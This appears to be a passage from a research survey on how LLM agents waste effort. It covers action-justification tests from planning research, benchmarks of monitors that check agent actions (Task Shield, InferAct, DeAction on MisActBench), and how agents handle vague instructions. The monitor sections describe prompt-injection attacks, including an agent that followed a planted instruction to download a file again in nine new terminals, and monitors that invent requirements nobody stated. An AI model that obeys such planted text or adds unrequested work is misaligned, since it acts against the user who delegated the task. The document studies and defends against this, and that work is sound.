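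The port in the sales example could pass a deletion test for the same reason. If porting the report to a new framework is the only step in the plan that speeds the report up, the plan fails without it. The port then counts as justified under this test, even if adding an index would have solved the problem in five minutes.

### What language-model agents lack

An agent often has no complete plan to delete steps from. It chooses each action after seeing the last result, so it follows something closer to a policy, which assigns an action to every situation. Removing the action for one situation leaves the agent stuck there, so every action looks necessary.

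Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati proposed a definition for this case in *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies* (2023). They delete the action from every sequence of actions by which the policy can lead from the situation to the goal, then check whether each remaining sequence could still work. The action is required only if deleting it breaks every sequence. This condition is so strict that it excludes a backup made before a database migration, because the backup isn't needed in runs where the migration succeeds, although most users would want it. Sreedharan and colleagues mention weaker conditions, such as breaking at least one sequence, but leave them to future work.

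Agents also lack a reliable model of what their actions will do. If somebody writes down that adding an index makes the report arrive on time, a program can prove that the index contributes to the goal, but the report will still be late if the shops send in their figures late. Without a model, you can test whether a step contributed by deleting it from a recorded run and replaying the rest, as some researchers do to label training data. This works only after the run, and only if the environment can be reset, which is impossible if the agent has sent an email.

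An agent's explanation of how a step leads to the goal can be true at every link even when the step is useless, so it doesn't prove that the step contributes. Backward justification, the weakest condition in Fink and Yang's ordering, requires only that an action supply a fact that the goal or a later useful action depends on. In their example, someone who wants a cup of hot water pours hot water into the cup and then microwaves it. The microwave step qualifies because it is the last one to make the water hot, although the water was already hot.

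Researchers can test agents formally by writing the missing description themselves. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four language models on 50 tasks written in ordinary language, such as stacking blocks or assigning patients to wards. Ten of the tasks were impossible. A program checked every action against a hidden formal model of the task.

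When the models had to write a complete plan, the best configuration solved 31 of the 40 possible tasks, but when they acted step by step, the best solved only 16. The environment can't explain the drop, because an agent acting step by step could have written the full plan first and then carried it out. Most failures came from an action whose preconditions didn't hold, which ended the attempt. Unnecessary steps were less of a problem, since 83% of the successful complete plans were as short as possible.

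The impossible tasks are more relevant to wasted work, because no step can contribute to a goal that no plan reaches. The models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, and wrongly declared a possible task impossible in 1 of 1,440. The researchers chose models without training in long reasoning, such as GPT-4o, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The method would work just as well on newer models, as long as someone writes the formal description.

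### Looking before acting

A deletion test undervalues information-gathering. Reading the log doesn't change the report, the database or the schedule, so every later step can run without it. If a slow query is the cause, Action Elimination would reduce the whole investigation to adding an index. But the agent couldn't have known this was the right fix without investigating.

Planning research therefore distinguishes epistemic actions, which inspect the world, from ontic actions, which change it. A proof can include epistemic actions if it treats the agent's knowledge as a fact. Knowing the cause would then be an effect of reading the log and a precondition for applying a fix. But the log may not show the cause, so before the agent reads it, that effect is only a possibility.

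The agent can apply a weaker test in advance. An inspection can help it choose only if at least two of the possible results would lead it to act differently. Timing the queries can help if a slow query would lead the agent to add an index and fast queries would lead it to turn to the mail server, but not if it will add the index either way. The exception is information the user wants for its own sake, as in the sales example, where the user asked why the report is late. Passing this test doesn't make an inspection worth the effort, which also depends on how likely each result is and how bad a wrong choice would be.

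Removing inspections can easily do more harm than good. In the step-by-step tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their state-changing actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. A check would have exposed many of the invalid actions that ended their attempts. But the lack of checks can't fully explain the failures, because the models did better when writing complete plans, where they couldn't check the state at all.

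### Sub-goals with success conditions

A full formal model is usually impractical, but an agent can at least state what each sub-task should achieve. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested this on 104 tasks on live websites. The model wrote its sub-goals in plain language in one condition and in PDDL in the other. PDDL is a standard planning language in which each sub-goal has explicit preconditions and effects. After the agent worked on a sub-goal, a language model checked whether the intended effects had occurred. If repeated attempts failed, the agent could revise its plan once.

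| Plans for the same tasks | Human | Plain language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of sub-goals | 3.04 | 5.51 | 4.39 |
| Average number of actions | 7.08 | 11.94 | 8.89 |
| Steps matching no human sub-goal | – | 29.4% | 15.4% |

Writing down preconditions and effects roughly halved the share of steps with no counterpart in the human plan. Those extra steps weren't all waste, since one was a sensible second search in case the first found nothing. A language model matched the steps to the human plan, and these figures come from one small model, GPT-5 nano.

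However, the structured plans left out more of the human steps after the agents revised them, with the share missing from the PDDL versions rising from 2.2% to 14.5%. Revising still improved the success rate, which suggests that matching a human plan is an imperfect measure of usefulness.

The agent still wasted actions when carrying out better sub-goals. About 34% of its actions left the page unchanged, and it completed only 36.4% of the tasks even with human-written plans. For an agent like this, checking only the plan would miss much of the useless work.

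An agent can also check whether a task's success condition already holds before running the task. Planning researchers call a sub-task whose condition already holds a phantom task. *Task Interaction in an HTN Planner* (Georgievski, Lazovik and Aiello, 2011) gives an example in which preparing an office and preparing a desk both include turning on the same light. The paper's planner skips the second instance if the light is still on. A coding agent could likewise list the existing indexes before creating one.

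But a success condition can't show that a sub-task was worth doing. An agent can meet a clear condition, such as "The dashboard loads and displays last night's figures", when the user didn't ask for a dashboard.

### The stated goal and the intention

People who look at a plan often want to know why a step is there. For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed automatically generated plans to 15 participants and collected 168 questions. Participants most often asked why the plan used an action rather than leaving it out (75 questions). The researchers' software answers by forbidding the action, computing a new plan and letting the user compare the two. This is more informative than deleting the action from the plan, because the new plan can contain a replacement. For example, if the user forbids the port, the new plan may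 add an index instead.

Any proof that a step contributes to the goal assumes that the user and the planner share that goal, because a step is only justified relative to a goal. Fink and Yang note that a plan for two goals may contain steps that become useless when someone reuses it for only one of them. A step that looks useless for the stated goal may also serve another goal that nobody wrote down.

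Suppose the formal goal in the sales example is only that the report is ready by six in the morning. A plan that drops half the figures to save time could then be perfectly justified. Testing the fix and backing up the database would both be removable, because neither makes the report ready any earlier. To get the right answers, someone would have to add the user's unstated wishes to the goal, including complete figures, a confirmed fix and a way to undo the changes. The agent has to infer these wishes or ask the user about them.

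## How well can a model judge whether a proposed action serves the user?

Language models can catch most actions that depart from the user's task, but they are much worse at noticing steps that are on topic but unnecessary. In the best published result on computer-use agents, a check flagged about three quarters of the misaligned actions and wrongly flagged about 7% of the others. In a separate test on redundant steps in customer-service runs, the best reported score was 24.88%.

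The checks Task Shield, InferAct and DeAction each use a language model to compare what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for. All three have been tested on the same set of actions.

### Task Shield compares instructions

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) presents a check designed to defend against planted instructions, which an attacker hides in a web page or document that an agent will read. A planted instruction may look harmless, but it usually won't help with anything the user requested. Task Shield therefore tests whether an instruction contributes to the user's task, not whether it looks dangerous.

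It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts every instruction from the user's message, including implied ones, and stores them as the user's tasks.
2. It does the same with the agent's next message, including any tool call.
3. It scores how much each of the agent's instructions contributes to each of the user's tasks, from 0 to 1, and adds up the scores. Intermediate steps and reasonable attempts count as contributions.
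4. If an instruction's total is zero, Task Shield blocks the tool call and sends the agent a warning and a reminder of the user's tasks. The agent can then propose something else.

To judge whether an action serves the user, a model needs the conversation so far, because a user can delegate tasks without naming each one. If a user asks an agent to complete their to-do list and the list includes paying the electricity bill, then paying the bill serves the user, even though they never mentioned it.

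Task Shield works well for its original purpose. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it reduced the success rate of the most effective attack tested from 47.69% to 2.07%. It also increased the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%.

The threshold of zero can still let wasted work through. In the sales example, the port to a new framework might score 0.1 for its small chance of helping and so pass, however many hours it took. A higher threshold might stop the port, but would probably also stop some small preparatory steps that the task needs.

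### InferAct guesses what the agent is trying to do

*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) presents InferAct, a method in which a language model reads an agent's actions and their results, then writes down the task the agent appears to be doing. The model then judges whether completing that task would also complete the user's task. If not, it judges whether the agent is at least on the right track, since an agent in the middle of a job hasn't completed it yet. InferAct raises an alarm only if both answers are no.

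In one example, a user wants white blackout shades that are 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. The agent finds shades that the seller can cut to size and is about to click "Buy Now". A model that only judged whether the run was correct approved the purchase. InferAct flagged it because it described the agent's task as buying a shade that can be custom cut, which isn't the same as buying one that measures 66 by 66 inches.

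InferAct runs only before actions that somebody has listed as critical, such as a purchase. When it raises an alarm, the user decides what to do. Fang and colleagues chose this design because checking every action would be expensive and would restrict the agent's exploration. With this design, InferAct would miss most wasted work, because nobody would list opening a log file as critical. Fang and colleagues also assume that the user's request is clear.

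The first comparison works in only one direction. Buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs satisfies a request for a vanity bench, but not every vanity bench satisfies a request for a grey one with metal legs. This makes sense for shopping, but it can miss work the user didn't request. An agent that fixes a late report and also builds a dashboard has still fixed the report, so the dashboard could pass.

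In the shopping tests, InferAct helped raise an agent's success rate from 30.0% to 47.7% over three rounds of correction, with a reviewer checking at most half of the tasks. Reviewing every task raised it to 57.0%. The reviewer was a language model with access to the right product, so a real user's corrections might help less.

### DeAction sends doubtful actions to a longer analysis

DeAction, by Ning and colleagues, checks each action of a computer-use agent before the action runs. The check doesn't use the agent's private reasoning, so it works with agents that don't expose that reasoning.

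DeAction receives the history of the run as short summaries. After each action, a language model compares the screenshots taken before and after it, then writes a sentence or two about what changed. A summary takes 41 tokens on average, compared with over 1,000 for a screenshot. The check was also more accurate with summaries than with screenshots.

The first stage is a fast check, in which a model decides whether the action is clearly and directly part of the task. Opening the email program is an obvious step if the user wants to send an email. DeAction approves such actions straight away and sends everything else to an analysis with four parts:

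- Is there text on the screen that might be trying to redirect the agent?
- What does the action do? A click is only a pair of coordinates, so the model has to work out which button lies there.
- What will probably happen as a result?
- Do the action and its likely result fit the user's objective?

If the answer to the last question is no, the agent receives the whole analysis as feedback and proposes another action, which goes through the same check. In the live tests, DeAction allowed up to three such corrections.

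DeAction's second stage mainly clears actions that the first stage flagged. In a sample of 566 actions, this removed many false alarms but also cleared some misaligned actions. The first stage, a fast check, flagged 86.7% of the misaligned actions when used alone, and 70.6% of its flags were correct. Adding the second stage's longer analysis raised the share of correct flags to 85.4% but lowered the share of misaligned actions caught to 75.1%.

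### Results on 2,264 labelled actions

Ning and colleagues compared the three checks on MisActBench, the benchmark they built on their definition of an aligned action. It contains 558 trajectories and 2,264 human-labelled actions, of which 1,000 are misaligned. In 562 of the misaligned actions, the agent followed planted instructions. In 210 it caused harm without any attack, and in 228 it did something harmless but irrelevant to the task.

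Precision is the share of flagged actions that were misaligned, and recall is the share of misaligned actions that the check flagged. The false-alarm rate is the share of aligned actions that the check flagged, which follows from precision, recall and the numbers of aligned and misaligned actions. All three checks used GPT-5.1 Thinking.

| Check | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
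| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% | About 7% |
| Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% | About 37% |
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% | About 44% |

The checks caught similar shares of the misaligned actions but differed mainly in how often they interrupted useful work. A check that stops more than a third of an agent's good actions would be unusable for most purposes. Even DeAction's precision would be lower on ordinary runs, where far fewer than 44% of actions are misaligned.

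The comparison favours DeAction, however. Its instructions to the model contain much the same definition and exceptions as the benchmark's labelling guidelines. Ning and colleagues had to adapt the other two checks to screenshots, and they used only part of Task Shield. They also ran InferAct on every kind of action, although it was designed for a few critical ones. Some of the false alarms may have occurred because a single click has little visible connection with a request such as "summarise this presentation".

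DeAction's performance also depends on the model it uses. With GPT-5.1 Instant, which reasons less, it caught 86.4% of misaligned actions, but its precision fell to 73.4% and its false-alarm rate rose to about 25%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it performed almost as well as with GPT-5.1 Thinking. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

### Harmless irrelevance is the hardest to catch

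The 228 irrelevant actions are the part of MisActBench closest to wasted work, and DeAction missed almost a third of them.

| Type of misaligned action | Number | Share that DeAction caught |
|---|---|---|
| Following planted instructions | 562 | 89.9% |
| Causing harm without an attack | 210 | 73.8% |
| Harmless but irrelevant | 228 | 67.7% |

These rates average about 81%, compared with 76.8% in the main results, so they probably come from a different setup. Their order is still plausible, because a planted instruction is often visible on the screen, while an irrelevant action leaves no such clue. Ning and colleagues note that missing an irrelevant action usually does little harm, since it only slows the agent down. That is reasonable when the aim is safety, but a check for wasted work is meant to prevent that slowdown.

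DeAction was also poor at classifying the misaligned actions it detected. Only 55.7% of those it labeled harmless but irrelevant actually were. A harness therefore couldn't safely rely on that label to log an action instead of blocking it.

Many of the deviations are artificial. Agents rarely cause harm on ordinary tasks without an attack, so the researchers had a language model choose a plausible mistake from 13 templates, such as deleting a file or changing the network settings. They ran the mistake as a separate task, spliced its actions into a normal run and replayed the result to check that it worked. Of the 438 misaligned actions that didn't come from an attack, 280 were in runs built this way. DeAction caught 72.5% of those 280 and 66.5% of those that arose without splicing, so the artificial cases seem slightly easier to catch.

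The templates mostly describe interference with the user's computer. None describes an agent that builds a dashboard, compares designs nobody asked for or investigates a question it has already answered. An annotator also removed some of the most obvious idle steps at the start of labelling by filtering out waiting and clicks on empty parts of the screen. A high score on MisActBench is therefore only indirect evidence that a check would reduce wasted work.

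### What changed when the check ran live

Ning and colleagues also ran DeAction alongside three computer-use agents, this time with GPT-5.1 Instant as the judge. DeAction cut the success rate of attacks by at least 90% for each agent. It made little difference to the agents' success rates on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks without attacks.

| Agent | Success without a check | Success with DeAction |
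|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 39.6% |

The figures without a check come from OSWorld's public leaderboard. The researchers didn't rerun those tests, so small differences could be due to chance or details of the setup. The results suggest that DeAction does no serious damage to ordinary work, but they don't show that it helps. The researchers tried Task Shield and InferAct only on OpenCUA-72B, which had a success rate of about 36.5% with each.

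Across all live tests, DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agents corrected 78% of these. "Corrected" means only that DeAction accepted a later proposal, not that the first one was wrong. Many of the first proposals may well have been reasonable, because DeAction flagged 15.9% of steps on ordinary tasks and 17.8% under attack, although the researchers had found misaligned actions to be rare without attacks. Some flags will have caught real mistakes, since these agents failed most of the tasks. But if many others led the agents to replace one reasonable action with another, that would explain why the success rate barely changed.

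The check took 7.2 seconds of an average 28.1-second step. The fast stage approved 45% of actions in about 3.2 seconds each, which kept the average down. In the tests on recorded actions, checking a step cost about 1.1 cents with GPT-5.1 Thinking throughout. Using the smaller GPT-5 mini for the summaries and the fast stage reduced this to 0.4 cents with almost no loss of accuracy. Using it for the longer analysis instead lowered recall from 75.1% to 65.7%, so that part needs a strong model.

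Ning and colleagues measured success and delay but not whether agents reached the same result in fewer steps, so these figures don't show how much work DeAction saved.

### A judge can have too narrow an idea of relevance

In one false alarm, a user wanted to copy a code repository to their home folder, and the agent proposed closing the file manager. DeAction flagged this as counterproductive because the open window might be useful later. The human label was "aligned" because the task required a terminal, and closing the window was a reasonable way to get back to the terminal.

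InferAct had a similar problem. An agent correctly completed a task to heat an apple and put it in the fridge, but GPT-4 Turbo raised an alarm because the apple might have needed slicing first. The model had added its own requirement, the same mistake that leads an agent to build an unrequested dashboard. Fang and colleagues point out that such considerations could be valuable outside a test, where users leave things unsaid.

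DeAction can also approve wasted work. In one run, an agent had already downloaded a dataset when it read a planted instruction to open ten terminals for the download. It proposed opening nine more and downloading the file again in each. DeAction approved because the instruction was in the document and downloading again would do no harm. The agent's history was enough to show that the extra downloads were wasted work.

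Other errors come from working with screenshots. In a presentation program, DeAction mistook the "Slide" menu for the "Window" menu and flagged a useful click. In another case, it predicted that a click would change text formatting, but the click opened the print dialog. Coding agents mostly issue written commands, which make the action explicit, so a check on them should make fewer such errors.

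How well DeAction transfers to new material is uncertain. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark that labels actions as safe or unsafe, reports an independent test in which DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 58% accurate, compared with 84% on MisActBench. Of the actions DeAction flagged as unsafe, 82% were unsafe, but it flagged only 21% of all the unsafe actions. The same model with a plain prompt was 60.2% accurate. These figures measure judgments of safety rather than usefulness, so they aren't error rates for wasted work, but they show that a check can score much higher on its designers' benchmark than elsewhere.

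### On topic but unnecessary

An aligned action may still be inefficient, and DeAction instructs the model to let an action pass if its progress is merely unclear. *Redundant or Necessary?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedundancyBench to test whether models can recognise unnecessary steps. It contains 200 customer-service runs by Qwen-3.6-Plus for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. People labelled each of the agent's tool calls as redundant or necessary.

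The models saw either one step at a time, a step with its neighbours, or the whole run at once. They were fairly good at judging whether a run contained any redundancy, with a best average score of 70.88%, but bad at finding the redundant steps. The best reported average on that task was 24.88%, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro when it saw each step with its neighbours, compared with 8.20% when it saw each step alone.

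The true best score may be slightly higher, because the averages reported for GPT-5.4 don't match its scores for the three kinds of business. A simple mean of those scores is 28.8% when the model saw whole runs. Results also varied greatly between businesses, with GPT-5.4 scoring 57.31% on the telephone company's runs and 8.03% on the shop's.

Models struggle only partly because they don't know the right solution. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of the correct actions for the airline tasks, its score on whole runs rose from 12.54% to only 24.37%. They suggest that models fail to follow how later steps depend on earlier ones.

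However, no check run before execution could predict all of these labels. A call that fails because of a network error counts as redundant, although nobody could have predicted the error. If a customer wants to cancel one flight and the agent looks up two, the second lookup counts as redundant even if it was a reasonable way to find the right booking. Under the definition by Ding and colleagues, which relies only on what was known beforehand, the failed call would not count as redundant, and the second lookup might not either.

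The two benchmarks also treat doubtful cases in opposite ways, since annotators for MisActBench gave an action the benefit of the doubt, while those for RedundancyBench marked a step as redundant if they weren't sure. This alone makes redundancy harder to agree on, so the gap between DeAction's results and the 24.88% is partly due to the labels. The low score still shows that a model shouldn't be allowed to delete steps on its own judgement, even when it can read the whole run.

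A program can catch some redundant actions without a model's judgement by comparing a proposed tool call with earlier ones and flagging exact repeats. It then only has to check whether anything relevant has changed since the earlier call.

### Single actions and whole sub-tasks

Checking actions one at a time is a poor way to catch large pieces of unwanted work. Once an agent has started building an unwanted dashboard, each further step, such as installing a charting library, follows naturally from the one before. DeAction instructs the model to judge only the current action, although the summaries give it some idea of where the run is heading. Ning and colleagues list this gradual drift as an open problem.

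It is better to check when the agent proposes the sub-task, because "Build a dashboard for the sales report" is much easier to compare with the user's request than a command that installs a library. Task Shield comes closest to this, since it also extracts sub-tasks from the agent's written messages, but the results on MisActBench cover only individual actions.

Some evidence also suggests that early checks matter most. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) examines 62 runs in which GPT-4 departed from the expected actions and changed something as a result. In over 87% of them, the departure began by the second step. The pattern may differ in runs that last for hours, because the agent has more opportunities to drift.

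### Microsoft's task-adherence check

Companies can already buy a check of this kind. Microsoft's *Task adherence* documentation describes a preview service that receives the conversation, descriptions of the available tools and the agent's planned tool call. It returns true with a short reason if it detects a risk, and false otherwise. The developer decides what happens next, and Microsoft suggests blocking the call, logging it or requiring a person's approval.

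In the documented examples, the agent is about to do more than the user asked. A customer asks how much mobile data they have used, and the agent is about to change their data plan. An employee asks how much leave they have left, and the agent is about to apply for some. A user asks for an email to a client, and the agent is about to send it when the user may have wanted only a draft. In all three, the mismatch is clear from the tool's name. None involves a harmless step that would only waste time, such as reading the same calendar twice.

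Microsoft's service accepts at most 100,000 characters of text, or roughly 25,000 tokens of English. An average coding run on SWE-bench Verified is about twice as long, so a developer would have to cut part of the history, which might include the earlier result that makes a new step redundant. Microsoft has tested the service only on English text and advises developers to test it for their own use. The documentation gives no precision, recall or false-alarm rate, so developers would have to measure these on a sample of their own agents' runs.

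## What should an agent do when the instruction leaves the intention open?

A check that compares an agent's actions with the written instruction can approve useless work, because the instruction may be incomplete, wrong or out of date. Suppose the user in the sales example had written, "Speed up the database query that delays the sales report." Adding an index fits that instruction. But if the report is late because the shops send in their figures late, the check will approve every step and the report will still be late.

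An agent that isn't sure what the user wants can look for evidence, make an assumption, try something small, or ask. The best choice depends mostly on who or what has the missing information.

### How an instruction can miss the intention

There are at least four ways, each of which could come up with the sales report:

- A detail is missing. The user wants the report "in the morning" but doesn't mention that the sales team starts at seven.
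- The goal is ambiguous. "Clean up the sales report" could mean correcting the figures, simplifying the layout or deleting old data.
- A premise is mistaken. The user blames a slow query, but the delay comes from the shops.
- The goal has changed. After making the request, the user learns that the company is replacing the nightly report with a live one.

A careful reader can often spot a missing detail or an ambiguous goal in the instruction. A mistaken premise is harder to notice because the instruction looks complete, so the agent has to test the user's claim against the evidence. If the user's goal changes, the files the agent can open may not show it. Unless the user sends a new message, an agent that checks its work against the original request will keep approving work, such as writing a report nobody will read, that the user no longer needs.

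### Inspect, assume, try or ask

The agent should usually start by inspecting the available evidence, since this doesn't interrupt anyone. The log may show what delayed the report, and the schedule shows when the report runs. But neither shows whether the user would like a dashboard.

Stating an assumption and proceeding works well for details that are easy to change later, such as the name of an index. But the user has to see the assumption in time to correct it. If the agent records it only in the log of an overnight run, a wrong guess can still waste six hours of work.

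Doing a small, reversible part first is useful when a result would settle the matter faster than a discussion. The agent could add the index to a copy of the database and time the report there. If "clean up" might mean a simpler layout, the agent could redesign one page and show the user. This doesn't work for a first step that can't be undone, such as sending the report to customers.

Asking the user makes sense when only they can answer. A question takes their attention, and one asked overnight may delay the work until morning, although the agent can continue with anything that doesn't depend on the answer. Asking is more worthwhile the more likely the agent's guess is to be wrong and the more work depends on that guess.

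In the sales example, the agent should read the log before asking anything, because the user has already said they don't know the cause. It can assume the figures must stay the same and say so. If a query is slow, it can try the index on the copy. If the shops are late, it should ask, because the user has to choose between a later report and one with missing figures. It can leave out the dashboard, or offer it in one line at the end.

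OpenAI's guidance for its models favours acting on reasonable assumptions, within limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* introduces the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. When instructions are underspecified, OpenAI expects an agent to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The October version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. These documents describe intended behaviour and aren't evidence that the models follow it.

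### Do agents notice that something is missing?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the 500 bug reports and feature requests in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o summarised each report so that a coding agent could understand the general problem but couldn't solve it from the summary alone. The summaries kept on average only 8.5% of the named items in the originals. Vague reports written by real people tend to contain more code, error messages and links, so the summaries give an agent less to work with than most real requests do.

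In the detection experiment, each agent received either the full report or the summary and could ask the user questions. The experiment used three prompts. The neutral one told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that success depended on having all the relevant details.

| Model | Asked about summaries / full reports, neutral prompt | Asked about summaries / full reports, strong prompt |
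|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

An ideal agent would ask about every summary and none of the full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, but with the neutral prompt it still did not ask about 44% of the summaries. Llama asked about both kinds equally often, so a question from it doesn't indicate that the request was unclear. Strong encouragement to ask made DeepSeek ask less, which suggests that a prompt that works for one model needs to be tested again on another.

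The experiment counted only questions asked in the first three turns. An agent that studied the code first and asked later would count as having missed the gap, even though studying the code first is often better.

### What the agents asked, and whether answers helped

Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions so that they could measure how much the answers helped. GPT-4o played the user and answered only from the full report, the developers' discussion of it and the names of the files to change. Each agent could consult it up to three times, with several questions at once.

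All six models solved significantly more issues with answers than with the summary alone, a relative improvement of up to 74%. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while DeepSeek reached 59% and Llama 54%. A real user might be less patient and know less, so the gains in practice are probably smaller.

Answers didn't reduce the work per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps with them and 65 without, while Qwen 3 Coder averaged about 65 either way. The work per successful task can still fall if the success rate rises faster than the work per attempt.

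The useful questions were specific and about things the user was likely to know. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method failed when given bytes instead of text, and the simulated user named it. Llama asked about known workarounds for another bug, but the user had no such information. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that the user didn't know or that were easy to find in the code.

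The two Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained almost as much information as Qwen 3 Coder with about four questions per task, compared with Qwen's six. In several runs, Qwen asked which files to change, received their locations and then searched the code for them anyway.

Guessing sometimes worked too. In one task, the summary left out how a program should interpret two-digit years. Qwen recalled what various technical standards recommend, assumed that the existing cutoff was wrong and implemented a correct fix. But SWE-bench Verified is public, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that some models' training data may have included the solutions. Guessing with the same confidence would be less safe in a company's private code.

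*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how different types of information affect success on software tasks to find which missing details are worth asking about. It then uses the results to train models to ask more productive questions.

### Vague words and missing requirements

The kind of gap may also matter. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, took 750 short programming problems and had GPT-4o make each one unclear in three ways:

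- It removed the goal. "Return the sum of all even numbers" became a request to "process" a list of numbers.
- It removed a requirement. A request for the shortest palindrome beginning with a given string became a request for a palindrome that uses the string.
- It replaced a precise term with a vague one. "Sort" became "organize".

GPT-4o solved 8.94% of the unclear problems when it had to write code without clarification, and 89.02% when researchers restored the missing information. The gap is this large partly because the unclear versions were meant to be unsolvable without a question or a lucky guess. The second figure is a best case, because the model didn't have to ask for the information.

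The success rate was lowest for vague terms, at 6.71%, compared with 9.76% for missing goals and 10.37% for missing requirements. Li and colleagues conclude that vague wording is the hardest kind to handle. One of their two problem sets has 164 problems, and the percentages match 11, 16 and 17 solved problems out of 164, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

They also tested how well eleven coding agents obtained the missing requirements from a scripted user. All the agents had instructions to ask when a task was unclear, so the results don't show whether they would have asked unprompted. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the requirements in an average of 1.5 turns, compared with 64.3% in 2.4 turns for Qwen2.5-Coder. GPT-5-Coder often combined related questions, for example by asking whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask one question,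 wait for the answer and only then identify what else it needed. If a user checks on an agent every few hours, each extra round could delay the task by half a day.

The models in these two clarification experiments all predate 2026, and newer ones may notice more. But the distinction between what an agent can find out and what only the user knows doesn't depend on the model.

### A short request can succeed and still cost more

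Missing information doesn't always make an agent fail, but finding it can take extra work. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi-K3 on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using twelve descriptions of each task and three effort settings. Repeating each combination fifteen times gave 2,700 runs. The fullest description had eight sections, including a user story (a short account of what the user needs and why), examples of correct behaviour, requirements and assumptions.

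Cutting the description down to a heading and the user story raised the cost by an estimated 29.7% and the number of turns by 16.4%, but didn't measurably change the success rate. Cost rose by 115% on one task and by between 13% and 24% on the other four. With only five tasks, the average cost increase is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of −0.3% to 66.8%.

The GPT-4o summaries in Ambig-SWE lowered success on tasks from the same benchmark, whereas Smékal's short user stories didn't. This is probably because the user stories still included the desired behaviour and a way to test it, so the agent could work out the rest from the code. The summaries often left out the correct behaviour. An agent can find other missing details by inspecting more, but it has to ask or guess when the instruction doesn't say what the correct behaviour is.

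A longer description isn't necessarily better. Removing the requirements, edge cases, assumptions, success criteria or list of key concepts made no clear difference to cost, but removing the examples of correct behaviour increased the number of turns by 7.0%. At low effort, the raw output of a failing test was the cheapest description on four of the five tasks, probably because it showed exactly what had to work. For the sales report, "It should arrive by 6:00 with the same totals as the current version" may help more than a page of background.

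Examples had less effect on the number of turns when the model reasoned more. Leaving them out increased the number of turns by 20.1% at low effort but only 2.1% at the maximum setting, where the agent investigated thoroughly even without them.

A strict turn limit is also more likely to cut off an agent working from a vague request. Smékal first stopped every run after 60 turns, and agents with short descriptions reached that limit more often than the others. When he reran the 112 interrupted runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 finished successfully.

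### Predicting the cost from one cheap run

Bai and colleagues found that agents are poor at estimating their own token use, so Smékal tried measuring it. He used four of the tasks to learn how token use changes with the description and the effort setting. He then ran the fifth task once, with the full description at low effort, and used the result to predict its token use under every other combination of description and effort.

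| Trial runs on the new task | Cost of the trial runs | Typical prediction error | Predictions within 50% of the actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$0 | 161% | 25% |
| 1 | \$0.11 | 36% | 67% |
| 10 | \$1.13 | 25% | 76% |

A user with one trial run would still have to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to set a budget that covers 90% of cases.

The trial is a complete attempt at the task, so if it succeeds, a user with a one-off bug has no reason to run the task again. A trial is more useful for recurring work, such as a weekly analysis of new sales data, where one run at a low effort setting could show whether a higher setting would fit the budget.

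### When the user points to the wrong cause

A wrong detail can cause more work than a missing one. In some of the experiments by Weinberger and Hozez, the prompt contained a false hint about the location of the bug, such as that the test files were probably to blame and the agent should start there. The hint multiplied reasoning tokens by a median of 2.61 across the models, while irrelevant background multiplied them by only 1.03.

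The extra reasoning mostly came before the agent changed any code, as it tried to fit the hint to what it was reading. If a user blames the database for the late report, the agent could avoid this by quickly checking the query times before planning any database work. It should then tell the user what it found, since the user may be basing other decisions on the same mistake.

An unclear scope lowered success to 83%, the lowest rate of any prompt in the benchmark, and increased reasoning by a factor of 1.44. None of the experiments described here changed the user's goal during a run, so they don't show how well agents handle such a change.

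### An instruction to stop early

Telling an agent to work efficiently can stop it from finding what the user left out. Weinberger and Hozez tested an instruction to make the smallest sufficient change and stop once the acceptance criteria were met. In the main benchmark, the instruction also told agents to open additional files "only when evidence requires it". On clearly specified tasks, it did no measurable harm and halved the amount of reasoning one model, GLM-5.2, did.

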